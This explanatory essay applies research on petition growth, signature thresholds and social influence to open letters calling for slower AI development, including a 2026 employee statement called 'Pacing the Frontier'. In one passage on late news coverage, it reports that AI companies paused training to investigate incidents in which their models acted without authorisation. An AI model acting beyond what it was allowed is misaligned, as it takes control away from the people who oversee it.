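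Petition A has twice the appeal but ends with 2.7 times as many signatures, because people who sign in the first hour bring in others during the second.

Suppose a celebrity's support temporarily doubles Petition B's appeal. If this happens in the first hour, B finishes with about 650 signatures instead of 433. If it happens in the last two hours, B finishes with 495. The late boost adds far fewer signatures even though it lasts twice as long, because by then each signature leads to very few others.

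With 1,000 signatures at launch, both petitions would finish ten times larger, which is a good reason to gather names privately first. This assumes that the thousandth signer recruits as many people as the first. That is doubtful for an employee letter, because coworkers will often ask the same colleagues to sign.

Yasseri and colleagues estimated the outreach factor by averaging the logarithms of all the signature counts at each hour. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition and keep a few huge petitions from dominating the average. The factor fell to 0.1 per cent after ten hours on the British site and after 30 hours on the White House site. At that level, the average logarithm grows by a thousandth of its value per hour, which for a petition with 3,000 signatures would mean about 24 new signatures in an hour.

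This kind of average gives a petition with 50 signatures about a third as much weight as one with 100,000, and there are far more small petitions than large ones. The ten-hour figure therefore mainly reflects how quickly small petitions fade. The few that reach 100,000 must keep growing for longer than the average suggests.

About half of the visitors to the British site came from Facebook or Twitter, which may explain why attention to petitions faded so quickly, since people who miss a post when it first appears rarely look for it later. Attention to petitions lasted somewhat longer than attention to stories on the link-sharing site Digg, where an earlier study found that novelty halved in about an hour.

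To test the model, Yasseri and colleagues compared the mean of the logarithms with their variance and found that the two rose in proportion, as their formula predicted. The formula may deserve caution, though, because if each petition had its own fixed appeal, the variance would rise with the square of the mean. The test therefore supports growth by multiplication better than it supports a fixed μ for each petition.

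### The dispute over S-shaped growth

Economists and sociologists had generally expected support for a cause to follow an S-shaped curve. A few people join at first while the rest wait to see whether others will. Participation takes off once enough have joined, then levels off when few willing people are left to join. An organiser who expected this pattern would tolerate a slow first month.

Yasseri and colleagues saw no slow start in the successful petitions, even in hourly data. In his post about the published article, Yasseri wrote that the team had tried for about three years to fit an S-shaped function, without success. He advised organisers to aim for strong initial momentum, because a critical mass was unlikely to build up later.

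The two kinds of growth are fairly similar, since the standard S-shaped curve also begins with exponential growth. In the worked example, Petition A gains 200 signatures in the first hour, then 300, 300, 180 and 108, so its total roughly follows an S-shaped curve over five hours. The accounts differ mostly in how long the early phase lasts and why growth slows. In the older account, growth slows because the supply of willing people runs out, while in the petition model it slows because the many willing people who remain never hear about the petition.

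Petitions elsewhere have also gained signatures late. Yasseri and colleagues cite a study by Jungherr and Jürgens of the most successful petitions on the German parliament's site, some of which gathered most of their signatures well after launch. In the United States, *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) charted the daily signatures on 3,682 petitions over 60 days and found that support for many of them surged just before a 30-day deadline, which gives supporters a reason to make one last effort. Reaching a target can have the opposite effect, as British petitions tended to slow down after 500 signatures on the old site or 100,000 on the new one.

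Calls to pause or slow AI development generally have no deadline or official signature target, so their organisers cannot count on a final rush. Supporters also have no number at which they can feel that the job is done.

Yasseri and colleagues qualified their conclusion in a way that matters for AI calls. They suggested that S-shaped growth may be a poor description where joining requires very little effort and the pool of possible participants is very large. Signing a British petition took a minute, and the new site did not display signers' names. They contrasted their results with a study of recruitment to Spanish protests through social media, which found an S-shaped curve. Many people joined those protests only after seeing that others had.

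An engineer who signs "Pacing the Frontier" under their own name is arguably closer to the Spanish protesters. The engineer's employer can see the signature, and only some tens of thousands of people are eligible to sign. A slow start and a takeoff could therefore have happened while employees were circulating the text privately, before the public saw a signature count. The organisers could settle the question by releasing the times of the private signatures without names.

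### Dated counts for the AI calls

"Pacing the Frontier" has the best public record of signature counts of any AI call, because several people noted its total during the first week. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 signatures as of the morning of 30 July. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in *Open letters about AI development*, a post dated 2 August, but he first wrote the text for his newsletter, so the count may be slightly older. Fortune (2026) was still reporting "more than 1,300" on 9 September.

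| Date in 2026 | Names | Increase since previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | | akrolsmir; The Next Web |
| 29 July | 1,171 | 37 | The statement's own site |
| 29 July, later count | 1,224 | 53 | thezvi |
| 30 July, morning | 1,293 | 69 | Notebookcheck |
| 2 August | 1,324 | 31 | Willison |
| 9 September | More than 1,300 | Unknown | Fortune |

Fortune also reported more than 1,200 names on 29 July, which fits thezvi's count. The list grew by about 90 names in the first day and another 69 by the following morning, then by about ten a day up to 2 August. Growth slowed rapidly, but over days rather than the hours typical of British petitions.

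People who had signed by launch, before most of the public knew the statement existed, made up 86 per cent of the signatories on 2 August. A later, undated count of 1,386 signatories would lower their share to 82 per cent.

Some very prominent people seem to have signed late, at least one of them a day or two after the launch. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was not among the 20 names at the top of the site when the total stood at 1,171, but both Notebookcheck and Willison listed him soon afterwards. Notebookcheck also named Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who was missing from the earlier top 20 too. Its article is not entirely reliable, since it apparently credits Sutskever with a comment about hacking tests that appeared on the site under the name of Meta's Dawn Song.

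The other calls have far fewer dated counts. The table below compares an early count with the best later one for each call.

| Call | Who could sign | Early count | Later count | Early count as share of later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Anyone | More than 1,100 (29 March 2023) | 31,810 (undated) | About 3.5% |
| *Statement on AI Risk* | AI experts and public figures | More than 300 (30 May 2023) | No dated count | Unknown |
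| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Anyone | More than 1,500 (22 October 2025) | 71,390 or 134,015 (both undated) | About 2% or 1% |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 (28 July 2026) | 1,324 (2 August 2026) | 86% |
| Scientists' letter on containment | Scientists | Around 400 (13 October 2026) | 499 (19 October 2026) | About 80% |

The containment letter's share would be 93 per cent if we use dpa-AFX's early figure of 463. It too had most of its signatures at the start, although six days is a short period to judge from.

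Struckman and Kupiec report that the 2023 letter gained more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, an average of over 800 a day. The average doesn't show whether most people signed in the first week, as the petition studies would suggest, or were prompted by some later event. The totals for the superintelligence statement are undated, so they don't show when people signed either.

### Why open and closed lists grow so differently

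Three of these calls had about 1,100 to 1,500 names in their first news reports. One then grew by less than a quarter, while the other two grew to more than 25 times their early size. A strong first day is therefore almost useless for comparing an open AI letter with a closed one, although it is the best sign of success for a British petition.

The most obvious difference is how many people could sign. Anyone with an email address could join the two Future of Life Institute lists. "Pacing the Frontier" had far fewer potential signatories. Andrew Trask's LinkedIn figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI staff total 26,259 people, though his Google figure may be too low. Only about 4 per cent of those employees had signed by the evening of launch day, so a shortage of eligible people was not why the list stopped growing.

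I think when each possible signer first heard of the text explains more. Employees of a few companies share offices and message channels, and many of those inclined to sign "Pacing the Frontier" had probably seen it before publication. The launch then brought in colleagues who had missed it or had been waiting to see who else would sign. Members of the public were invited to sign the 2023 letter only when it was published, and could not have signed earlier unless they found the leaked version.

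The share of names present at launch also depends on when the organisers decide to publish. If "Pacing the Frontier" had gone public with 300 names and the other signatories had joined in the following weeks, the final list would have been identical, but only 23 per cent of it would have been there at launch. A high launch share may therefore mean that the organisers waited longer to publish, so it does not show that the public launch drew little interest.

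Personal risk may also affect how quickly people sign. A member of the public risks little by joining tens of thousands of others, whereas an employee might worry about a promotion. This should make employees slower to sign, but they may still do so before publication, because an organiser who approaches them in private has time to answer their doubts.

Judging by the two closed lists, the final total for a closed list is perhaps 10 to 25 per cent above the launch figure. That estimate rests on only two cases, and one of them covers less than a week. For an open letter, the early count of well-known signatories is almost no help in predicting the final total, and a second count a day or two later would be much more useful.

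### Queues, imported names and late news

A public counter records when organisers publish a name, which may be days after the person signed. Suppose 10,000 people sign an open letter on its first day and nobody signs after that, but the organisers can check only 1,000 names a day. The counter will climb steadily for ten days and then stop. A reader would think that interest lasted ten days and then suddenly ended, when everyone had signed on the first day.

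The vetting backlog must have distorted the 2023 letter's count in a similar way. The published total would have stayed flat during the busiest days and risen later.

"Pacing the Frontier" seems to have had a shorter queue. On the evening of 28 July, Trask counted 41 more signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google than appear in the copy of the launch list. He may have counted some names twice, but the site's next recorded total was also 37 higher, so the organisers were probably adding people within hours.

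Totals can also jump when organisers import names from elsewhere. If the Future of Life Institute added Ekō's 5,000 petition signatures to the *Statement on Superintelligence* all at once, the count would have jumped by 5,000, although Ekō may have taken weeks to collect them.

Some jumps in a signature count reflect real bursts of signing rather than a queue or an import. In *Temporal dynamics of online petitions*, Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and Brockmann (2017) found long quiet spells between periods of rapid signing. The gaps between signatures varied more in popular petitions than in unpopular ones, but the popular petitions came out as less bursty when the researchers accounted for the order of the gaps. Only eight of the roughly 3,550 petitions were in the group with the most signatures, so the comparison rests on few large petitions. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that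 signatures arrived smoothly between two dated counts.

News coverage can bring an open letter new signers long after launch, but it seems to have done little for "Pacing the Frontier". By 9 September, according to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Employees had far more reason to think about slowing down than in July. If Fortune's count of "more than 1,300" signatories was up to date, and meant fewer than 1,400, the list had gained at most 75 names in over five weeks. But the reporter may equally have reused an August figure, which would miss any later growth.

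## Do people sign because others have signed?

Experiments on petitions suggest that showing potential signers who, or how many, have already signed (called social information) brings in some extra signatures, though usually not many. Signature counts show when people signed, but not why. An employee who opens a letter with 1,134 names on it may sign because of the names, or may have agreed with the text before seeing them.

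### A hundred people waiting for each other

The standard theory comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must have joined before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the costs. Granovetter mostly wrote about riots, where each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the theory to cover any yes-or-no decision that depends on how many others say yes. In strikes, for example, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because untenured teachers are easier to dismiss.

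His best-known example also works with a letter. Imagine 100 employees who can all see how many colleagues have signed. One has a threshold of 0 and will sign even if nobody else has. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first employee signs, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1. Their two signatures are enough for the next employee, and eventually all 100 have signed.

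If one employee's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the letter stops at one name, because after the first employee signs, everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first workforce as united and the second as indifferent, although 99 of the 100 employees have the same threshold in both. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

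The example also suggests why organisers approach people privately. If they privately persuade one more employee to sign the stalled letter, the count rises from one to two. Both employees with a threshold of 2 then sign, and the rest follow until all 100 have signed.

Granovetter's general rule is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 per cent have joined by one step, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will have joined by the next. The process stops when F(r) = r, because nobody still waiting has seen enough others join.

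Real people are less rigid than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed rule with a probability of joining. It is 50 per cent when the number of participants equals a person's threshold, higher when there are more participants and lower when there are fewer. In the less random of their two main versions, an employee with a threshold of 2 who sees one signature has a 45 per cent chance of signing at each step, so the stalled letter would probably start gaining signatures again very soon. An employee whose threshold is 20 above the current count has a chance of less than 2 per cent.

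Macy and Evtushenko found that a little individual randomness made outcomes much less sensitive to one missing person. People in their model can also drop out again, which signatories rarely do, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that one missing person would stop a letter from spreading. A large gap in the number of signatures people need to see before signing is more worrying for an organiser. If everyone in a company would sign after seeing 50 names and nobody would sign before, the letter could fail even though the whole workforce supports it.

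### What a larger number does

Researchers cannot observe a threshold directly, but they can show people different signature counts and compare how many sign. Margetts, John and colleagues (2011), in *Social information and political participation on the internet*, did this with 668 people, who took part from their own computers for £6 to £8 in vouchers. Each person considered six petitions on international issues, including climate change, whaling and cluster bombs. A control group of 173 saw no signature counts. The other 495 saw two petitions with fewer than 100 signatures, two with between 100 and a million, and two with more than a million. The researchers randomly varied which petitions had small, medium or large counts, all of which came from real petitions on the same issues.

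| Signatures shown | Share of petitions that participants agreed to sign | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 61.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 60.6% | −0.9 points |
| 100 to 1 million | 63.4% | +1.9 points |
| More than 1 million | 66.7% | +5.2 points |

Only the effect of the largest numbers was statistically significant. The results are weak evidence for the tipping point that Margetts and colleagues suggested might exist at around a million signatures. The gap in signing between the medium and large numbers was 3.3 points, which could easily arise by chance with about 990 decisions in each group. They also did not find that signing rose steadily with the exact number shown, even among petitions with more than a million signatures.

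Participants could also give 20p of their payment to each cause. Large numbers of earlier signatories had no significant effect on these donations. If social information matters less when support costs money, it might also matter less when support risks something else, such as an employer's goodwill. But everyone decided whether to sign before deciding whether to donate, so some may have felt they had already done their part.

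Showing people that only a few dozen others had signed did not measurably discourage them from signing. This is reassuring for organisers, who start with no signatures.

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success and compared them with others that received no help. In one experiment, they donated to 100 of 200 new crowdfunding projects that had no backers. In others, they gave endorsements, awards or petition signatures. The recipients generally did better afterwards than those that received no help. Merit cannot explain the difference, because the researchers chose the recipients at random. Larger gifts helped only slightly more than small ones.

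The petition experiment was the least convincing of the set. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* that, across 200 Change.org petitions, added signatures had no significant effect on later signing. They thought the sample might have been too small. This is plausible, since a few petitions attract most of the signatures on such sites, and one very popular petition in either the treatment or control group can hide a modest difference between them.

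Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, and this time the added signatures had a significant effect. The effect was small, however, and they concluded that displayed popularity may play only a minor role in the outcome of collective action. If a petition has a strong first day, most of its later growth is probably not due to the displayed signature count.

Seeing that others are active can even reduce a person's effort. During an election campaign, researchers told randomly chosen canvassers for a major European party how much canvassing their colleagues intended to do. Those who learned that their colleagues planned to do more than they had expected did less themselves. The temptation to leave the work to others is much weaker for a letter, since signing takes a minute rather than the hours canvassing takes. Still, an engineer who sees 1,000 names may reasonably wonder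 whether another would add much.

### Hearing about a petition and seeing familiar names

A signature can also lead to more signatures by making people aware of the petition. If a signer posts a link, friends who would have signed regardless of who else had now know that the petition exists. The total rises just as it would if they had been waiting for others to sign first, so a growth curve cannot separate the two explanations.

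The influence of other people's signatures is hard to isolate even in a good natural experiment, as a change to the British government's petition site shows. In late March 2012, the site's managers added a box to its homepage listing the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. They expected it to attract more signatures overall without changing which petitions people signed. Hale and colleagues (2018) found that it changed which petitions people signed but did not increase signatures overall.

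The site gained about 11,800 signatures a day from the start of 2012 until late March, and about 7,300 a day from then to the end of June. The box probably did not cause this fall, since interest in the new site was already fading, but it clearly produced no surge. Signatures did become more concentrated on the leading petitions. Hale and colleagues found that the weekly average Gini coefficient rose from 0.85 to 0.92. The coefficient is 0 when every petition has the same number of signatures and approaches 1 when one petition has nearly all of them.

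They then compared petitions in neighbouring positions in the box, after subtracting each petition's average hourly growth over the previous 18 hours. The petition in first place gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour than the one in second, and the petition in third gained between 0.2 and 2.1 more than the one in fourth. Growth did not differ significantly between any other neighbouring positions, including sixth and seventh, although visitors had to click a link to see the seventh.

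These visitors may have wanted to back a popular cause, or may just have signed the first interesting petition they saw. A box with six randomly chosen petitions might also have brought those six more signatures. Hale and colleagues inferred that some people, whom they called "aimless petitioners", come to the site without a particular petition in mind and look for something to sign.

Hale and colleagues' estimate of how many visitors the box influenced is less persuasive. About 40 per cent of active visits passed through the homepage. If every one of those visitors had signed a top petition because of the box, the Gini coefficient should have risen by about 0.06. It rose by 0.07, and they concluded that the box had influenced almost everyone who saw it. But an increase above the theoretical maximum seems at least as likely to mean that something else had changed too. For example, people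 were creating fewer new petitions by then, and the visitor figures came from a later period.

Two experiments on Twitter give clearer evidence that a direct request matters. Private messages about a petition, sent to randomly chosen followers of a nonprofit advocacy group, were highly effective at increasing support, while the group's public tweets had no effect. In the second experiment, some people who received the message tweeted a link, and their followers became more likely to sign. Yasseri and colleagues reached a similar view from their hourly petition data, suggesting that learning that a petition exists matters more than who shared it. But they inferred this from the shape of the growth curves and had no data on how individual signers had heard of a petition.

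Familiar names probably have an effect of their own. The best evidence comes from a voting experiment that Bond, Fariss and colleagues ran on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional elections, published as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). Most users saw a message encouraging them to vote, a count of users who said they had voted, and the faces of up to six friends who had said so. About 600,000 randomly chosen users saw the message and the count without the faces, and a similar number saw no message.

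About 20 per cent of those who saw faces clicked a button saying they had voted, compared with 18 per cent of those who saw only the count. Public voting records showed that actual turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who had seen the faces than in either of the other groups. The count alone made no detectable difference to turnout. The effect of the faces on any one voter was tiny, but it suggests that seeing six friends can persuade people more than seeing a total in the millions.

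The faces belonged to friends, not experts, so the experiment does not show what a Nobel laureate's name would do. On an employee letter the two can overlap, because a respected researcher may also be the reader's manager or office neighbour. Hale and colleagues (2013) suggested that people close to a petition's creator may have a lower threshold for signing it, and that their signatures then encourage people with higher thresholds and weaker ties. This would explain why the first signatories tend to be the organisers' friends, but the researchers did not test this mechanism.

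### Keeping a private opinion private

None of these experiments asked people to take much of a risk. Many of the people that organisers of an AI letter want to recruit may already agree with it but worry about saying so, because they don't know how their manager would react or whether anyone would support them.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for the extreme form of this, in which people misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure. In his account, a person has a private preference and chooses a public one, weighing the discomfort of being dishonest against the rewards and punishments from others. Punishment usually becomes less likely as more people speak up, so each person has a threshold for how many others must speak up before they will be honest. If most people conceal their views, everyone underestimates how many others agree,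 which encourages further concealment.

Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Citizens who disliked their governments had publicly supported them for years. Once the first demonstrations grew, others learned how many people shared their dislike, and public support collapsed within weeks. Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification as one of several explanations scholars have offered for such surprises.

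An AI employee who praises the company's pace in a meeting while privately thinking it reckless is falsifying their opinion. Ignoring a letter is not falsification, because silence is compatible with any opinion, but it can mislead colleagues in much the same way. If 40 per cent of a team is worried and nobody mentions it, each worried member may think no one else is.

The pressure can also encourage people to sign. With Anthropic's leaders backing "Pacing the Frontier", an employee there who thought the statement was misguided might still have signed it to fit in. Anthropic's high share of signatories therefore has at least two possible explanations: greater concern about AI and greater comfort in expressing it there. But the pressure to sign cannot have been overwhelming, since most staff had not signed by the first evening.

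Preference falsification is hard to prove. A short list of signatories could mean that people are afraid to sign or that they disagree, and Kuran's theory is compatible with both. A confidential survey of staff, run by someone outside the company, would distinguish between these explanations much better than any letter could. If 60 per cent supported a slowdown in the survey and 5 per cent signed a letter asking for one, fear would be a plausible explanation for the gap, although some people just dislike signing things.

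### Making an opinion common knowledge

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. An opinion can be widely shared without being common knowledge. Suppose 400 engineers at a company all want slower development and each has told one trusted friend. Each knows that someone agrees, but none knows that there are 400. If a researcher then privately emails the figure to every engineer, they all know it, but none can be sure that the others received the email. A public list of all 400 names removes this doubt, because anyone who reads it can see that their colleagues can read it too.

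The difference between private agreement and agreement that everyone knows about matters most when people want to act only if others do. An engineer might happily help draft rules for slowing down if colleagues at rival companies were doing the same, and otherwise see it as a waste of time. Knowing that those colleagues privately agree is not enough if they might think they are alone, because then they may not act.

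John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment quoted by CNN that the July 2026 statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

Other signatories hoped that a public show of agreement would help bring about a coordinated slowdown. In the comments saved by akrolsmir, the Google engineer Jeff Klingner argued that coordination becomes possible once people at companies in both China and the United States can see that the others also think they need to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon, and thought that showing broad agreement on the statement was a valuable step.

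Schulman's claim is the most defensible because he described only what the signatories had endorsed. The list could not make it common knowledge that they wanted to slow down now, because some of them did not. It also could not show what people in China thought, because nearly all the signatories worked for American companies. A vague text attracts more signatories, but readers can be less sure what those signatories support.

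A public list can also make it common knowledge that support is weak. If an organiser publishes a letter with 12 names and it still has 12 a month later, colleagues who suspected that support was thin now know that everyone else has seen the same evidence. They may become less willing to raise the subject. Organisers who wait until they have enough names to look respectable therefore protect the cause as well as the signatories.

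### How organisers protect the first to sign

When a letter is public from the start, the first person to sign bears all the risk for hours or days without knowing whether anyone will follow. If organizers collect signatures privately and publish them all at once, nobody has to be the first public name. An employee can sign privately and first appear in public alongside a thousand others, so journalists and managers cannot tell from the list who signed first.

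Collecting signatures privately doesn't remove all of the risk for early signers, who must trust the organisers not to reveal the order in which people signed. Potential signers also have to take the organisers' word for how many others have joined. If they believe a claim such as "We have 300 people already", it has the same effect as a public counter.

Organisers can go further and promise to publish only after a minimum number have signed. An employee with a threshold of 200 would refuse to join a public list with three names on it, but could safely be the fourth to sign a list that stays secret until it reaches 200, because nobody outside would find out if it fell short. Margetts and colleagues mention PledgeBank, a British website that applied this idea to ordinary good causes. Its users promised to do something if a certain number of others did it too. In the example of 100 employees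 where nobody had a threshold of 1, such a promise would have worked better than a visible counter, since everyone could have committed at the same time.

Signing anonymously also reduces the risk, because the employer can see that someone has signed but not who. A person who would sign by name only after 500 others had signed might sign anonymously after 20, or without waiting for anyone. The anonymous signatories of the July statement still added to the total that others saw.

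Anonymous signatures did less to encourage others to sign than named ones would have. A friend who would have recognised the signer's name gets no reassurance from an anonymous entry, and colleagues can see that the signer thought it safer to hide. If most entries were anonymous, a hesitant reader could conclude that signing was dangerous. Anonymity also protects signers less at small companies, because a reader who sees "Anonymous" beside the name of a firm with 15 employees has few people to guess from.

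Prominent people can help others most by signing early under their own names. They are hard to punish, like the tenured teachers in Granovetter's strike example. An engineer who sees the company's chief scientist on the list can be fairly sure that management will not treat signing as disloyal. This is a good reason to list such people first, as the organisers of the July statement did.

### Do petition experiments apply to AI employees?

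The participants in the experiments were mostly strangers supporting causes that had nothing to do with their jobs. Margetts and colleagues required them to enter their names and addresses but kept their decisions anonymous. By contrast, someone who works in AI signs a statement about their own industry, often by name, where colleagues and managers can read it.

The importance of being asked should carry over best to AI employees, because people can't sign a letter they haven't heard of. But being asked probably explains less about why some employees sign and others don't than it does for the public, since news of a letter spreads quickly around an office. The "aimless petitioners" have no obvious counterpart among AI employees, who rarely look online for statements about their employer to sign.

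The size of the effect that signature counts had on participants should not carry over to letters signed by AI employees. A million signatures is about 2 per cent of British adults, and the participants were not told how many people could have signed. An AI employee can compare 1,134 signatures with a workforce of some tens of thousands and may know dozens of the signers. A large count suggests to strangers that a petition might succeed, and it also suggests to employees that the company cannot easily punish everyone who signed. The number of signatures should therefore matter more on a letter that the employer opposes, and familiar names should probably matter even more.

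"Pacing the Frontier" is a weak test of this because two of the main employers supported it, but its slow growth after publication is still informative. If thousands of employees had been privately willing to sign and were only waiting for others to do so, far more than 190 should have joined by 2 August after seeing more than 1,100 names. Some may have been waiting for a much larger number, but most people who needed only a moderate number had probably already signed while it circulated privately.

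None of the experiments described above used an expert letter, so these judgements about AI employees rest on theory and on one list. Organisers could test them directly by sending the same private invitation to two randomly chosen groups of employees and telling only one group how many people had already signed. If about 10 per cent of people normally accept, about 700 invitations per group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 15 per cent. A third group could see a few respected names without the count. Colleagues would compare invitations, so it would be safer to assign whole teams to each version than individuals, though this would require more people.

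## Why do experts sign, and how does the wording decide who will?

Most of the experts who explained why they signed the 2023 pause letter did not expect a pause, and some did not think a pause was the right request. They signed because they thought the letter would do some good anyway. The wording of a call therefore affects who signs it, but a signature is a poor guide to how much of the text the signer believes.

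### What early signatories of the pause letter wanted

The best evidence comes from 37 responses collected by MIT students Struckman and Kupiec. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, then to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, whose inboxes they could be sure of reaching. People without time for a 30-minute interview could fill in an online form.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one, and he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signatory had not read the whole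 text.

Others did want a pause. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it wise to give everybody a chance to breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than the letter. He considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop, because he thought even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

Koppel's fear of extinction was unusual in the group. Vardi said that doomsday was not upon us and that people should deal with the "clear and present danger". The signatories talked more about misinformation, fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said it was bad engineering for companies to release products they did not understand, and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things".

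Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, explained how someone could sign despite such differences. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," he said. He had weighed up the letter and found that, on average, it matched his beliefs.

Many signatories hoped to influence people who had more power over AI than they did. Several sympathised with the developers, whom they saw as trapped in a race. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop too. Reiner hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed the companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know. Perilli was more sceptical. He thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would not let a group of researchers get in their way.

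Winfield put his hopes in regulators, who he said would make a difference when a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more reliable, would have been happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates disagreed with the letter's request but signed because he expected its main signatories to give it a public impact. Famous names can thus attract people who are not persuaded by them but expect them to influence journalists.

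### How far these answers can be trusted

Only about a quarter of the people the students emailed replied. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the most serious selection bias is that they set out to hear from signatories. Their results cannot show why others refused to sign, or the views of people who wanted caution but disliked the proposed solution. One contributor, a retired Microsoft executive, had not signed. Choosing people with public email addresses probably favoured academics, and the extra emails to MIT gave one university more weight. The sample also leaves out the tens of thousands of people who later signed through the website.

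The timing of the interviews may also have affected the answers. Almost all took place between late April and early May 2023, at least four weeks after the letter was published. By then no company had paused, and critics had attacked the letter from several directions. Someone who had hoped for a pause in March could easily say in late April that nobody had ever expected one. Contributors also approved how the paper presented them, which guards against misquotation but lets people tidy up their reasons.

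The appendix contains the form questions and charts of the answers to ten statements, each rated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The statements sensibly separate whether a moratorium was necessary from whether it would happen. Others covered whether the letter reflected the signatory's own thoughts and whether signatories were largely united. But the forms were for people who had not been interviewed, so the charts probably cover only about 16 of the 37 contributors, with each person accounting for about 6 per cent of the answers. The paper mostly describes the interview responses with words such as "few" and "many" rather than counts.

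WIRED concluded from the study that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity", in a passage quoted by MIT News. This fairly describes the people who replied, but 37 contributions are not enough to estimate a percentage for the whole list. They do show that several well-informed people signed a call for a pause while rejecting its main request, so readers can't assume that a signatory agrees with what a letter asks for.

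### What a longer or stronger text costs

A longer text gives people more to disagree with. Suppose a letter makes ten claims, each accepted by 90 per cent of the invited experts. If their objections are unrelated, and anyone who rejects a single claim refuses to sign, 35 per cent will sign (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), compared with 90 per cent for a letter that makes just one of those claims.

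The real loss should be smaller, since a person who rejects one claim about runaway AI will probably reject the next. Many experts also judge a letter as Rosman did, by whether they agree with it on the whole. For them, an extra claim can be a reason to sign. The 2023 letter included questions about both automating away jobs and losing control of civilisation, so someone who worried only about jobs could find their concern in it. Struckman and Kupiec thought its concrete proposal had helped bring people together.

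A stronger ask deters people for a different reason, which is that somebody has to carry it out. If a chief executive signs a request to stop training large models, journalists will ask whether the company has stopped, but a professor who signs it has no such training to stop. Strong asks therefore tend to lose the people with the most power to carry them out. A weak ask can win those people over, but it requires very little of them.

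The three best-known texts made different choices.

| Text | What it asserts or requests | What a signatory can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction |
| 2023 extinction statement | AI poses a risk of extinction, and reducing it should be a global priority | Every policy, including whether to slow down |
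| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | AI progress may outrun human control, and the US should support work on tools for pacing it | What the tools should be, and whether anyone should ever use them |

The extinction statement makes the most alarming claim of the three but is the vaguest about action. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended its brevity in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). He said that in a longer statement the core message could get lost and "people might object to small details". He hoped the sentence would inspire more thought about policies.

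Several prominent people who had not signed the pause letter signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. One was Sam Altman, who had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement had even less nuance, as Meyer pointed out, but it did not mention a pause. Meyer suspected that company leaders liked the lack of detail because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. This is plausible, though leaders who sincerely feared extinction would have found the statement just as easy to sign.

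The wording does not explain every new signatory. Geoffrey Hinton had avoided criticising any company while he worked at Google, but he left shortly before the extinction statement appeared and might by then have signed a stronger text. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the most famous signatories of the pause letter, did not sign the new statement, and neither did anyone from Meta.

The extinction statement asked for much less than the pause letter but had fewer early signatories. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, just over 350 people had signed the statement when it came out, compared with more than 1,100 for the letter early on. However, the two lists were open to different people, and nobody has properly tested the wording by offering both texts to the same group. The main evidence that a softer request attracts more support is who signed the statement,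 above all the heads of companies whose work a pause would have stopped.

### How the July 2026 letter won over people who disagreed

"Pacing the Frontier" made a request that company leaders could support, and its organisers worded it carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought it mattered that the text separates preparing from acting, and pacing from pausing. He also pointed out that it does not state the full extent of the danger, so signatories don't have to endorse a particular view of it.

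The letter's wording also makes it easier to sign. In the second sentence, the signatories write that leading AI companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research. Someone who thinks the companies are wrong can still accept this as a description of what they believe. The signatories then claim directly that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun human understanding or control, but they go on to write only that society "may need the option" to buy time.

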